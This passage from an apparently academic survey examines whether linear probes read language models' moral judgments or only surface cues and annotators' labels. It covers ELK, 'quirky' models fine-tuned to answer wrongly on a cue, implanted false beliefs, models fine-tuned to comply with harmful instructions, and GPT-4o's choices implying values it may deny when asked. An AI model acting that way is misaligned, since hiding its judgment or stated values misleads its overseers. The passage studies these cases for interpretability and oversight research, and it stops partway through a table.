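Yu and colleagues' comparison has a milder version of the problem. Their baseline used runs of three to five letters from the scenario, and their blame probes beat it at most layers of the three larger models. They don't claim the same for the two smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't favour the probes everywhere. The main probes also had an advantage over the baseline, which used only the scenario. They used the hidden state just before the model gave its verdict, after it had written out its reasoning, perhaps including a sentence like "he knew the workers were inside". This may not have mattered much, because probes on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, were slightly more accurate on average (73.8% against 71.1%).

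A word-count classifier can match a probe's accuracy even if the probe doesn't rely on words, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. When their accuracies match, the dataset can't distinguish the two, and researchers need one that can.

### Transfer to an unseen construction

The third row of the table comes from a dataset that Reblitz-Richardson built for this purpose. It has 200 pairs of sentences, 50 for each of four constructions. The sentences in each pair describe the same action and differ by one or two words that are fairly mild by themselves.

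| Construction | Moral version | Immoral version |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to *protect* her younger brother | … to *humiliate* her younger brother |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the *hungry* stranger | … to the *wealthy* stranger |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister *safe* | … to keep his sister *hurt* |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the *innocent* prisoner | … to free the *guilty* prisoner |

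A list of 47 banned words excludes terms such as "murder", "stole" and "torture". A classifier using word counts still gets 63% right, because it can learn from any word that differs within a pair.

The main test trains a probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. On the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.848 over the four held-out constructions (range 0.80 to 0.91), nearly as high as the 0.858 it reached when trained on all four. The word-count baseline's accuracy fell to 0.598. The probe's accuracy was about 0.55 on the untrained model, rose to 0.67 by training step 2,000 and 0.78 by step 5,000, and levelled off near 0.82 around step 9,000.

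Reblitz-Richardson gives the most weight to the role construction, where the word-count baseline scores lowest, at 0.57. The probe scored 0.85 on role pairs after training on other role pairs, and 0.81 after training only on the other three constructions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that "the model reads moral valence from context".

This is the strongest lexical control reported for a moral probe, and it rules out a probe that memorised which of the contrasting words go with which label. It less clearly rules out a probe that uses the valence of single words. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant, and "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant. A probe that learned from the motive pairs that unpleasant words go with immoral acts would get the consequence pair right without using the rest of the sentence. A word-count baseline can't generalise in this way, because a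 word that is missing from the training set has no score. Its performance was therefore bound to fall on this test, and the drop to 0.598 is little evidence of how well a probe could do using valence alone.

Some pairs count against the valence explanation. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", yet giving bread to the hungry stranger is the moral act. If many of the target pairs are like this, a probe that relied on valence would have scored below 50% on them, but no held-out construction averaged below 80%. One could settle the question with little computation by training a classifier on averaged word vectors, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, or on the averaged input vectors that Abdelwahab and colleagues used to detect ambition, and testing it on the held-out construction. If it scored around 0.60, the probe's 0.848 would be good evidence that the model had used the context.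 If it scored 0.80, the words alone could explain nearly all of the probe's accuracy.

Reblitz-Richardson describes three further controls but doesn't run them: holding out every sentence that contains a given word, swapping loaded words adversarially, and testing on paraphrases. Reblitz-Richardson argues that testing on held-out constructions is stricter than all three together. It may be stricter than the first, but adversarial swaps could directly separate valence from moral content, which holding out a construction doesn't do.

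The labels are also limited because they record only which version whoever wrote the pairs meant to be moral, with no vote by annotators. In the role example, a judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner appears to count as moral if the prisoner is innocent, though many people would call the gift a bribe.

### The objection that no baseline is enough

In a 2020 paper called *Classifier probes may just learn from linear context features*, Jenny Kunz and Marco Kuhlmann showed that a token's hidden state contains a good deal of information about which words are next to it. A probe might learn a grammatical task from those words even if the model had no representation of grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann argued that strong baselines and weak probes help to estimate how hard a task is to learn from a given set of hidden states, but give no basis for conclusions about what kind of structure those states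 contain.

Much the same objection applies to moral probes, because hidden states also preserve the words that annotators read when they judged each scenario. Abdelwahab and colleagues, citing Kunz and Kuhlmann, concede that "the probe learned it" and "the model encodes it" are ends of a continuum, and that some of their own accuracy may come from what the probe learned.

A linear probe can't learn every set of labels from words. It can only add up scores, and some labels don't follow from any such sum.

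| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| She freed the innocent man. | not wrong |
| She jailed the guilty man. | not wrong |
| She freed the guilty man. | wrong |
| She jailed the innocent man. | wrong |

Let f, j, i and g be a classifier's scores for "freed", "jailed", "innocent" and "guilty", and suppose it labels a sentence "wrong" whenever the total is above some threshold. To get all four sentences right, f + i and j + g must both be at or below the threshold, while f + g and j + i must both be above it. This is impossible because both pairs of totals add up to f + i + j + g, so no choice of scores gets more than three of the four right. Cover's guarantee doesn't apply because it requires points in general position, and the word counts of these four sentences are the corners of a parallelogram, so they all lie on one plane.

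The same limit applies to averaged word vectors and to a probe on a model's averaged input vectors. If a linear probe on a later layer classifies all four correctly, some layer must have combined the verb with its object. The valence of single words can't explain the result either, because every word appears once with each label.

The researcher would also run this test on an untrained model, because even random layers mix neighbouring words to some extent, and a probe with enough labels might exploit the mixture. The researcher would write many such sets of four, with pairs like "rewarded" and "punished" or "honest" and "corrupt", hold out some sets whose verbs and objects don't appear in the probe's training data, and compare the two models on those. If the probe succeeded only on the trained model, that would show that pretraining had taught the model to relate an action to the person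 it is done to.

This claim is narrower than the one Kunz and Kuhlmann attacked, and their objection doesn't apply to it because it concerns a combination that the probe can't make. It doesn't show that the model represents anything as wrong. The hidden state might represent only that a man got what he deserved, which is one consideration among several, and the probe would still supply the step from that to "wrong".

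## Rewording, transfer and intervention tests on moral probes

Baselines and control tasks help show what else could have produced a probe's score. Researchers can also test the probe under conditions its training didn't cover. They can reword a scenario to see whether the probe's output stays the same, train the probe on one kind of moral case and test it on another, or change the hidden state along the probe's direction to see whether the model's verdict changes. Xu and colleagues did all three with ETHICS. They added the rewording and intervention results after submitting their paper, and those results weaken much of what they had concluded from the transfer tests.

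### Probes for five kinds of moral label

Xu and colleagues used six models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen-2.5-72B. They rewrote every ETHICS item as a prompt to answer (A) or (B), then trained a separate linear probe for each of the five subsets at every layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% and the utilitarianism probe 84%. They took this gap as a sign that the model encodes character more readily than consequences.

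A more mundane possible explanation is that a constant answer scores higher on the virtue data than on the utilitarianism data. In the virtue subset, Hendrycks and colleagues paired each scenario with five traits, only one of which fits, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. On the utilitarianism pairs, a constant answer is right half the time. If Xu and colleagues kept those proportions, their virtue probe beat a constant answer by 15 percentage points and their utilitarianism probe beat it by 34.

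Instead of using control tasks, they set three conditions in advance: transfer between subsets had to be uneven, disagreement between probes had to predict inconsistent answers, and the patterns had to recur across model families. A cue in the dataset would be enough to meet the last condition, because all six models were given the same ETHICS text and the cue would produce the same pattern in each.

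### Rewording the scenario

A rewording test changes an item's words but keeps its meaning. "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" might become "The dog next door got some meat of mine that was past its date." People should label the new version too, because a small change in wording can change the judgment. If "expired" became "old," for example, the meat might be fine for a dog. The researcher then runs both versions through the model and compares the probe's outputs.

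The probe's accuracy limits how often its outputs on an original and its rewording can differ. With two labels, the outputs differ only when one of them is wrong. So if the probe is right on a share p of the originals and a share q of the rewordings, its outputs agree on at least p + q − 1 of the items. A probe that is 95% accurate on both versions must give the same output at least 90% of the time. If it is 95% accurate on the originals but gives the same output only 60% of the time, its accuracy on the rewordings can't be above 65%.

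Xu and colleagues rephrased test scenarios and found a low correlation between the probes' predictions for the original and rephrased versions. They concluded that the probes partly rely on wording specific to the ETHICS templates, and that this qualifies all their claims about ethical representations. This is good evidence for the view that probes learn cues in the wording, especially since the makers of ETHICS took unusual trouble to remove cues.

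The result would be easier to interpret alongside the model's answers to the same rewordings, since stated verdicts also shift with phrasing. The instability would come from the model if its answers changed on the same items as the probe's outputs, and from the probe if the model's answers stayed the same.

Passing a rewording test is weak evidence that a probe reads the model's judgment. A good paraphrase keeps the facts of the scenario, such as the spoiled meat or the neighbour's ownership of the dog, and it keeps the unpleasantness. A probe that reads only valence, or that adds up the morally relevant facts itself, will therefore give the same output for both versions.

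### What uneven transfer can show

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues ran each probe from 65% of the model's depth on the other four subsets. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe classified 67% of virtue items correctly, while the commonsense probe classified only 51% of justice items correctly. They argued that probes relying on generic surface cues, or reading a single good-or-bad dimension, would transfer equally well to every subset. Since transfer was uneven, they ruled out both explanations.

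The argument about cues holds only if every subset contains the same cues. Suppose that probes can detect only gloomy vocabulary and sentence length, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. In subset A, gloomy words match the label 90% of the time and length doesn't predict it. In subset B, length matches the label 90% of the time and gloomy words don't predict it. In subset C, length matches the label 90% of the time and gloomy words match it 70% of the time. A probe trained on C predicts the label from length whenever the two cues conflict.

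| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Transfer is uneven and asymmetric, since A transfers to C at 70% and C to A at 50%. None of these probes detects anything moral.

The real subsets differ at least as much as the invented ones. Commonsense items are stories told by a narrator, deontology items pair a request with an excuse, and many justice items have the form "X deserves Y because of Z". Xu and colleagues also gave each subset its own question, such as "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" for virtue and "Is this scenario just?" for justice. A probe that had learned the features of one format would do well on another only to the extent that the two formats shared those features.

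Uneven transfer also isn't evidence against a single good-or-bad dimension, because some subsets' labels don't record whether something is good. Some record whether a word fits a person's behavior. The correct label is "yes" for "polite" when a man holds the lift door and for "rude" when he presses the close button, though only the first act is kind. A probe that measured goodness perfectly would do badly on such items.

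The transfer figures also combine two kinds of failure. A probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and the threshold may stop working on new text while the direction still ranks items correctly. Reblitz-Richardson found this with probes trained on short moral statements and tested on longer dilemmas. The probes for authority and loyalty classified the dilemmas at close to chance. Ranking needs no threshold, and the probes for all six moral themes ranked a dilemma above its neutral twin more than 95% of the time.

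A misplaced threshold could also explain why Xu and colleagues' probes stayed very confident even where transfer failed. If a change of format moves every item far to the same side of the threshold, the probe confidently gives every item the same answer and is right about half the time on a balanced test set. Reporting the AUC of each transfer would show whether this had happened. The 67% on virtue raises a different doubt, because always answering "no" would score 80% on that subset in its original proportions.

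A better transfer test would vary the template and the type of case separately. The researcher could put every scenario into every template, asking whether the act was morally acceptable and whether it was just in both the dog and the meat scenarios. If transfer depended on the template and not on the type of case, the probe would have learned the format.

The remaining condition concerned disagreement between the deontology and utilitarianism probes. Xu and colleagues defined a conflict score for each scenario,

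C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' outputs and c = 2|p − 0.5| is the confidence of each. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They then sampled ten answers per scenario and measured how much the answers varied. The correlation with the conflict score was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. They acknowledge that harder scenarios could raise both quantities. It is also doubtful that the score measures a conflict between duty and consequences. The utilitarianism probe learned to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, and the deontology probe learned to assess one excuse or duty, so at least one of them was always reading a kind of prompt that it hadn't trained on.

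### Directions that moral themes have in common

One can also compare the directions that different probes have learned, rather than test a probe on new cases. The directions for Reblitz-Richardson's six moral themes had an average cosine of 0.26, as already mentioned. Those for the non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged close to zero. The non-moral probes all reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, so their directions weren't just noise.

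When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six kinds of non-moral text with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53, higher than for the moral themes, because every probe had partly learned to recognise those neutral sentences. The main experiment removed this effect by giving each sentence its own neutral twin, a method worth copying.

The moral directions share something, but the six concepts they are compared with, such as tense and topic, are unrelated, so one would expect their average cosine to be near zero. The moral themes are related to each other, and the sentences that express them are often upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a matched set of emotionally positive and negative sentences without moral content. Sentences about grief, fear, illness and bad weather would work. If their directions also had an average cosine near 0.26, emotional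 charge could explain the whole result.

Reblitz-Richardson also derived directions from a published collection of moral vignettes and compared them with the original ones, theme by theme, in OLMo-2 7B. The cosines ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, which is above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. But all the moral directions share a component, so even directions for different themes would align somewhat. The result is therefore only weak evidence that each theme's direction carries over to new text.

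*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* has a stronger control. The team studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 one-sentence vignettes for each foundation and a similar set about breaches of social convention. To get each direction, they subtracted the average hidden state for a comparison set from the average for one foundation. When the comparison set is the social breaches, both sets describe someone breaking a norm. Automatic sentiment scores also didn't differ consistently between the moral and social vignettes. Loyalty vignettes scored as more positive than the social ones and authority vignettes as more negative, so the five directions are unlikely to be a single direction for unpleasantness.

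The team then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to build the vectors. Across the seven base models, which had no training as assistants, the median AUC ranged from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority. These figures are for the layer that separated the posts best, so they overstate how well a typical layer does. In Llama-3.1-8B before assistant training, a third of the layers on average ranked the posts the wrong way round. An AUC of 0.6 is evidence that something carries over from vignettes to ordinary writing, but it is far too low to show that the model's moral concepts are "isomorphic to human judgment".

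The two studies also found different arrangements of the themes. Reblitz-Richardson found care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, while *Tracing Moral Foundations* found sanctity separate from the other foundations in 12 of 14 models. Neither found the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts. The arrangement seems to depend on the test sentences and the measure at least as much as on the models.

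### Steering along the probe's direction

All of these tests leave the model alone. Steering intervenes in it, by adding a multiple of some direction v to the hidden state partway through the computation:

h′ = h + αv

The later layers then take h′ as input. If v carries the model's judgment that an act is wrong, a positive α should make the model more likely to answer "wrong", and a negative α less likely.

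Xu and colleagues found that steering along their probes' directions shifted the models' preference between (A) and (B) but did not improve accuracy on the ethical questions. They concluded that the probes' boundary has no causal link to moral reasoning.

The accuracy result supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Steering adds the same vector for every scenario, so it tends to push all the answers the same way. At the last layer, the answer margin m = u·h becomes m + α(u·v) for every item, which is the same as moving the threshold. On a balanced test set with a well-placed threshold, this can only lower accuracy, even if v is exactly the direction the model uses to judge. We should therefore expect no improvement on either view.

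The shift between (A) and (B) is more revealing because the probe's labels in the utilitarianism prompts correspond to the letters of the correct answers. The label is 1 when the more pleasant scenario is in position A and 0 when it is in position B. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce one of those letters. A direction for "answer A" would get high accuracy there, and adding it would favour (A) regardless of the scenarios.

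Making (A) stand for "wrong" in half of the prompts and (B) in the other half would separate the two possibilities. A direction that represents a moral verdict should then favour (A) in the first half and (B) in the second, while a direction that represents the letter would favour (A) in both.

*Tracing Moral Foundations* reports much more successful steering. The team added each foundation's direction to the hidden state and asked the model to rate the items of a standard moral questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5. They tried seven values of the steering strength α, ranging from −20% to +20% of the hidden state's usual length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for that foundation rose roughly linearly with α.

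The team used the same questionnaire to choose the layer for each combination, though, searching every layer and keeping the one with the steepest upward slope among those where a straight line fitted well. A small push in almost any direction changes a model's output almost linearly, and a random direction would give an upward slope at about half the layers. With 28 or more layers to choose from, many random directions might also pass. Running random directions through the same search would show how many of the 68 successes to expect by chance.

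Their results on other questionnaires avoid some of this problem, because the team kept the layer they had already chosen. Steering moved the models' answers about personal values and political ideology in the ways that moral psychology predicts. They also checked that steering did not simply damage the models. In the 11 models they tested, scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by at most 2.25 points within the main range of strengths. (One of the 11, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26.45% before any steering, about what guessing gives on four options, so it had almost nothing to lose.)

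Steering of this kind shows that changing a model's activations along a direction can change its answer. Steering towards care may raise agreement with statements about compassion because it makes the model favour words about suffering and kindness. To study whether the model relies on that direction without steering, researchers usually remove the direction.

### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

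Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it. With ŵ the probe's direction scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The probe can no longer extract anything from h′. *Refit the Probe* explains why the model's subsequent accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed the information, although researchers often conclude that it did if accuracy falls and that it didn't if accuracy holds.

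Suppose a hidden state stores a yes-or-no fact y in two places, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one trained on the edited hidden states recovers y perfectly from the second place. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers also read the first place, and doesn't change if they read the second. Since y was available throughout, neither outcome shows whether the model needed it.

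The same thing happened in small networks trained on formal tasks. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even. In one network, a probe for the answer was 98.7% accurate before the probe's direction was removed, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. In a task about the depth of nested brackets, removing the direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

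A better test repeats the removal. The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes all of those directions from the running model and, for comparison, deletes the same number of random ones. On the odd-or-even task and another about the order of operations, this test showed that the networks needed information that had looked unused when only one direction was removed. Removing one direction had lowered their above-chance accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%. Removing the whole set lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%.

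One trained network was an exception. It still solved the task after 23 removals had brought a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%. This result would be expected if a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, or that the model can also get from a source no linear probe detects.

None of these tasks involved morality, and moral labels would make the test harder to interpret. Removing every direction that predicts "wrong" would also remove valence, which predicts "wrong" too, and the facts about harm, ownership and consent that a probe could combine. If the model's verdicts then got much worse, it might have lost a moral judgment or only the information needed to make one. Researchers could reduce this problem by training the probes on scenarios that balance valence against the label, with as many pleasant wrongs as unpleasant ones. The size of the hidden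 state is another obstacle. In pretrained models with 768 numbers per hidden state, only 4 of 16 attempts reduced probe accuracy to chance within 256 removals, and OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 per hidden state.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Information is present in a model if some classifier can recover it from the hidden states. The model uses that information if changing it changes the answer. Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini measured both for moral verdicts in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Their experiments give evidence of how language models produce such verdicts.

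They wrote pairs of short phrases in which a small change makes one version better than the other, and kept the 227 pairs on which five annotators largely agreed. Eighty pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involve other norms, such as prudence (forgetting to inspect a tent before a camping trip) or politeness (avoiding the host at a party). The other 40 describe things, such as a good or bad harvest. They gave each phrase, followed by "is morally" or just "is", to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to next words like "right" and "wrong".

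Liga and colleagues looked for the components responsible among the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Using an earlier set of moral pairs, they ran the worse version of a pair with one head's output copied from the better version and recorded how far the answer moved. They chose ten heads in each model this way. They then removed these heads' contribution on the new pairs by replacing it with its average, and measured how much of the model's preference for the better version disappeared.

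| Prompt | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Example sentences, then the phrase and "is" | 18% | 21% |
| The phrase and "is", nothing else | 24% | 22% |
| A question whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| The phrase and "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% |

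*The scoring differs between prompts, so the figures are best compared across a row.*

Although the team selected the heads using moral pairs, the models relied on them about as much for prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and for 400 scenarios from ETHICS. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. So the models use these heads when they assess the kind of scenario used to train moral probes.

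When the models had to pick between lettered options (last row of the table), removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models, and in two models it strengthened the preference. A model may use a partly different process to answer (A) or (B) than to call an act wrong, so a probe trained on lettered prompts, like Xu and colleagues', may miss the heads that matter in other formats.

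The heads respond to more than norms. Liga and colleagues wrote 66 further pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle, and kept the 58 that passed screening by three language models. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads contributed as large a share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. The models depend on evaluative machinery for moral verdicts, and much of it also responds to bad luck, which fits the worry about valence.

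Steering gave a similar result. The team averaged the differences between the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs and added the result to the hidden state. The models then rated the moral phrases more favourably too, in all 14 cases. A direction can therefore change moral verdicts without being specifically moral, which also limits what we can conclude from the steering results in *Tracing Moral Foundations*.

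Liga and colleagues also examined features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often call a feature "moral" if it is more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. The features the team found this way mostly responded to the word "morally". In one dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B, changing the last word of neutral prompts to "morally" raised the features' average activity from 0.001 to 0.096, and changing the last word of moral prompts to "typically" lowered it from 0.150 to 0.007. A probe trained on moral and neutral prompts that end differently could likewise detect the endings rather than the moral content.

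The models do represent which kind of norm is involved. A linear classifier trained on the output of the ten selected heads identified the right kind out of five 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on ten random heads also scored 83%. But removing the selected heads weakens the verdicts far more than removing random ones, so a classifier's accuracy on a set of heads doesn't show how much the verdicts depend on them.

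The models make some use of the information about the standard. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with words such as "morality" and "ethics". The preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, and in seven of the eight models it fell by more than the preference on other pairs. This is the study's best evidence that the verdict uses specifically moral information, though that information accounts for only a small part of the verdict.

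## Tests on cases where the model and the annotators disagree

Steering and removal can show that a model uses some piece of information, but not whose judgment a probe reproduces. When the model and the annotators agree about an act, a probe that reads the model's judgment gives the same answer as one that has learned the annotators' labels. Telling the two probes apart therefore requires testing them on acts about which the model and the annotators disagree.

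Suppose a test set contains 1,000 acts, and we somehow know the model's own judgment of each. That judgment matches the annotators' labels on 850 of them, so a probe that reads it perfectly will score 85%. A probe that scores 90% has matched the labels on 900 acts, so on at least 50 it gave the annotators' answer where the model's judgment was different. It could differ from the model's judgment on as many as 250 acts, if it matched the labels on all 150 disputed acts and missed 100 of the others.

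A score of exactly 85% is ambiguous too, because a probe that predicts the labels and makes some mistakes can also reach it.

| Probe | Matches labels on 850 agreed acts | Matches labels on 150 disputed acts | Overall score | Matches the model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the judgment perfectly | 850 | 0 | 85% | 1,000 |
| Predicts the labels, with errors spread evenly | 722 | 128 | 85% | 744 |

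Training on human labels also favours a probe that predicts those labels over one that reads the model's judgment, because every act in the training set on which the model and the annotators disagree raises the loss of the judgment-reading probe.

In practice, researchers know only the model's stated verdicts. If those verdicts match the labels on 850 acts, a probe that scores 90% could be reading judgments the model doesn't state, or it could have learned the labels. This ambiguity remains even after researchers correct any misplaced threshold in the model's answers. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence of the model's judgment that comes from neither the annotators nor the verdict in question.

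ETHICS is a poor source of disputed acts because it leaves out dilemmas. When a capable model disagrees with an ETHICS label, the cause is at least as likely to be a misreading or a labelling error as a different moral view.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard description of the general problem in AI safety. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. In some forecasts, a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera, but the footage looks fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have forecast the footage correctly. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.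 People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be confident of the answer.

At least two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers are identical on every training scene that people label correctly and differ only when tampering is good enough to fool a person. If people mislabel any training scenes, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

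A supervised moral probe could likewise learn either to report the model's judgment or to predict the annotators' labels. A linear probe is too simple to simulate an annotator from scratch, but the language model may already have done most of that computation. Because it learned from a vast amount of human writing, it may well represent what most people would say about an act, separately from any verdict of its own. A probe that read this representation accurately would be reading something real in the model, but not the model's own judgment.

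Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about labelling errors. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than some alternative, or training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They also note that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. These remedies assume that the questions have correct answers. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. They write that it is "way outside the scope" to ask an AI how good an action's consequences are. They would leave such questions to people's future selves and rely on the AI to keep people safe in the meantime.

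When a model excuses an act that the annotators condemned, researchers can't check who is right the way they could check whether the diamond is there. Even if the annotators made no mistake, the human simulator can score better on the labels than a probe that reports the model's judgment. This only requires the model to disagree with the annotators, as it does on 150 of 1,000 acts in the invented example. But a moral probe is supposed to report what the model judges, and that question can have an answer even if nobody can settle whether the act was wrong. Researchers therefore need an independent standard for the model's judgment. They can train a model so that they know its answers in advance, or they can infer its values from its choices.

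### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, none of them moral, which gave 96 quirky models. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, Bob answers based only on whether the second contains words like "not" and "never". Alice and Bob therefore agree on some questions and disagree on others, and the correct answer to each is known.

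The team trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output is correct, so the labels fit the true answer and the model's upcoming output equally well. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts and, in one analysis, scored them only on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On these questions, an AUC of 1 means the probe's scores match Alice's answers, and an AUC of 0 means they match Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly matched Alice's answers while the model was answering as Bob. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs (each question written twice, once with each answer attached), recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

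In later layers, some probes followed Bob's output instead. A researcher who sees only Alice's prompts can't detect this, because the probes can do well on those prompts either way. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer whose AUC is at least 95% of the way from chance to the best layer's AUC. Two methods that learn without labels recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's. Such methods can also find a character's opinion instead of the truth. On two datasets, about capital cities and authors, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover.

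This result is encouraging for factual questions, but it would be bad for a moral probe. In a moral version of the test, the annotators' verdicts would replace Alice's answers and an unusual moral code would replace Bob's. A probe that kept reporting the annotators' verdicts while the model judged by the other code would pass Mallen and colleagues' test, but it would be a human simulator. Their reverse experiment adds to the worry, because probes trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts didn't follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. It seems a model can represent several sets of answers at once, and the labels determine which set a probe picks up.

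Probes sometimes follow the model's judgment instead of the standard used to label their training data. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in language models, by prompting or by fine-tuning, and then applied probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding real facts as false. This result may differ from the one for Bob because Bob's errors belong to a named character, whereas the implanted claims were presented as facts about the world.

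Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built another model with a known answer by training it to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Work on harmful requests is closer to morality, but nobody independently knows what the models in it judged. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed an internal signal of harmfulness. The models may still have judged the requests harmful while complying with them, but the signal would also have stayed the same if it only detected dangerous topics.

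### Probes trained on a model's own choices

Another approach takes the training targets from the model itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, to average out any preference for the option called A or B. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it, with some room for inconsistency:

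P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict μ and σ² from the hidden state for a single outcome. The probes predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and for the largest models they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

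These probes take their labels from the model's own choices, so they can't learn an annotator's conventions from the labels. This removes the main worry about supervised moral probes. But if a model systematically chose against its own judgment, a probe that read the judgment would count as inaccurate, and training would push it towards predicting the choices. A probe trained this way can smooth out noisy answers, but it can't be evidence of a judgment that the model never acts on. It can still fit its labels from irrelevant features. If a model tends to prefer outcomes about animals to outcomes about money, a probe can predict many of its choices just by detecting the topic.

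A model's choices can show something different about it than its direct answers do. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others, but Mazeika and colleagues report that it may deny this when asked directly. One could train a probe on an open model's choices and test it on cases where the choices and direct answers conflict. However, this test would compare two kinds of output and might not involve any hidden judgment.

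*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of what such a probe reads. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, then trained a linear probe to predict the resulting utilities. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A second probe, trained on vectors from a text encoder (a separate model that summarises what a text is about), did worse for both models.

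They then told Gemma to adopt an evil persona and compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless rewrites on the same topics. A probe that had only learned to give harmful tasks low scores should keep doing so under the persona.

| Average score, harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
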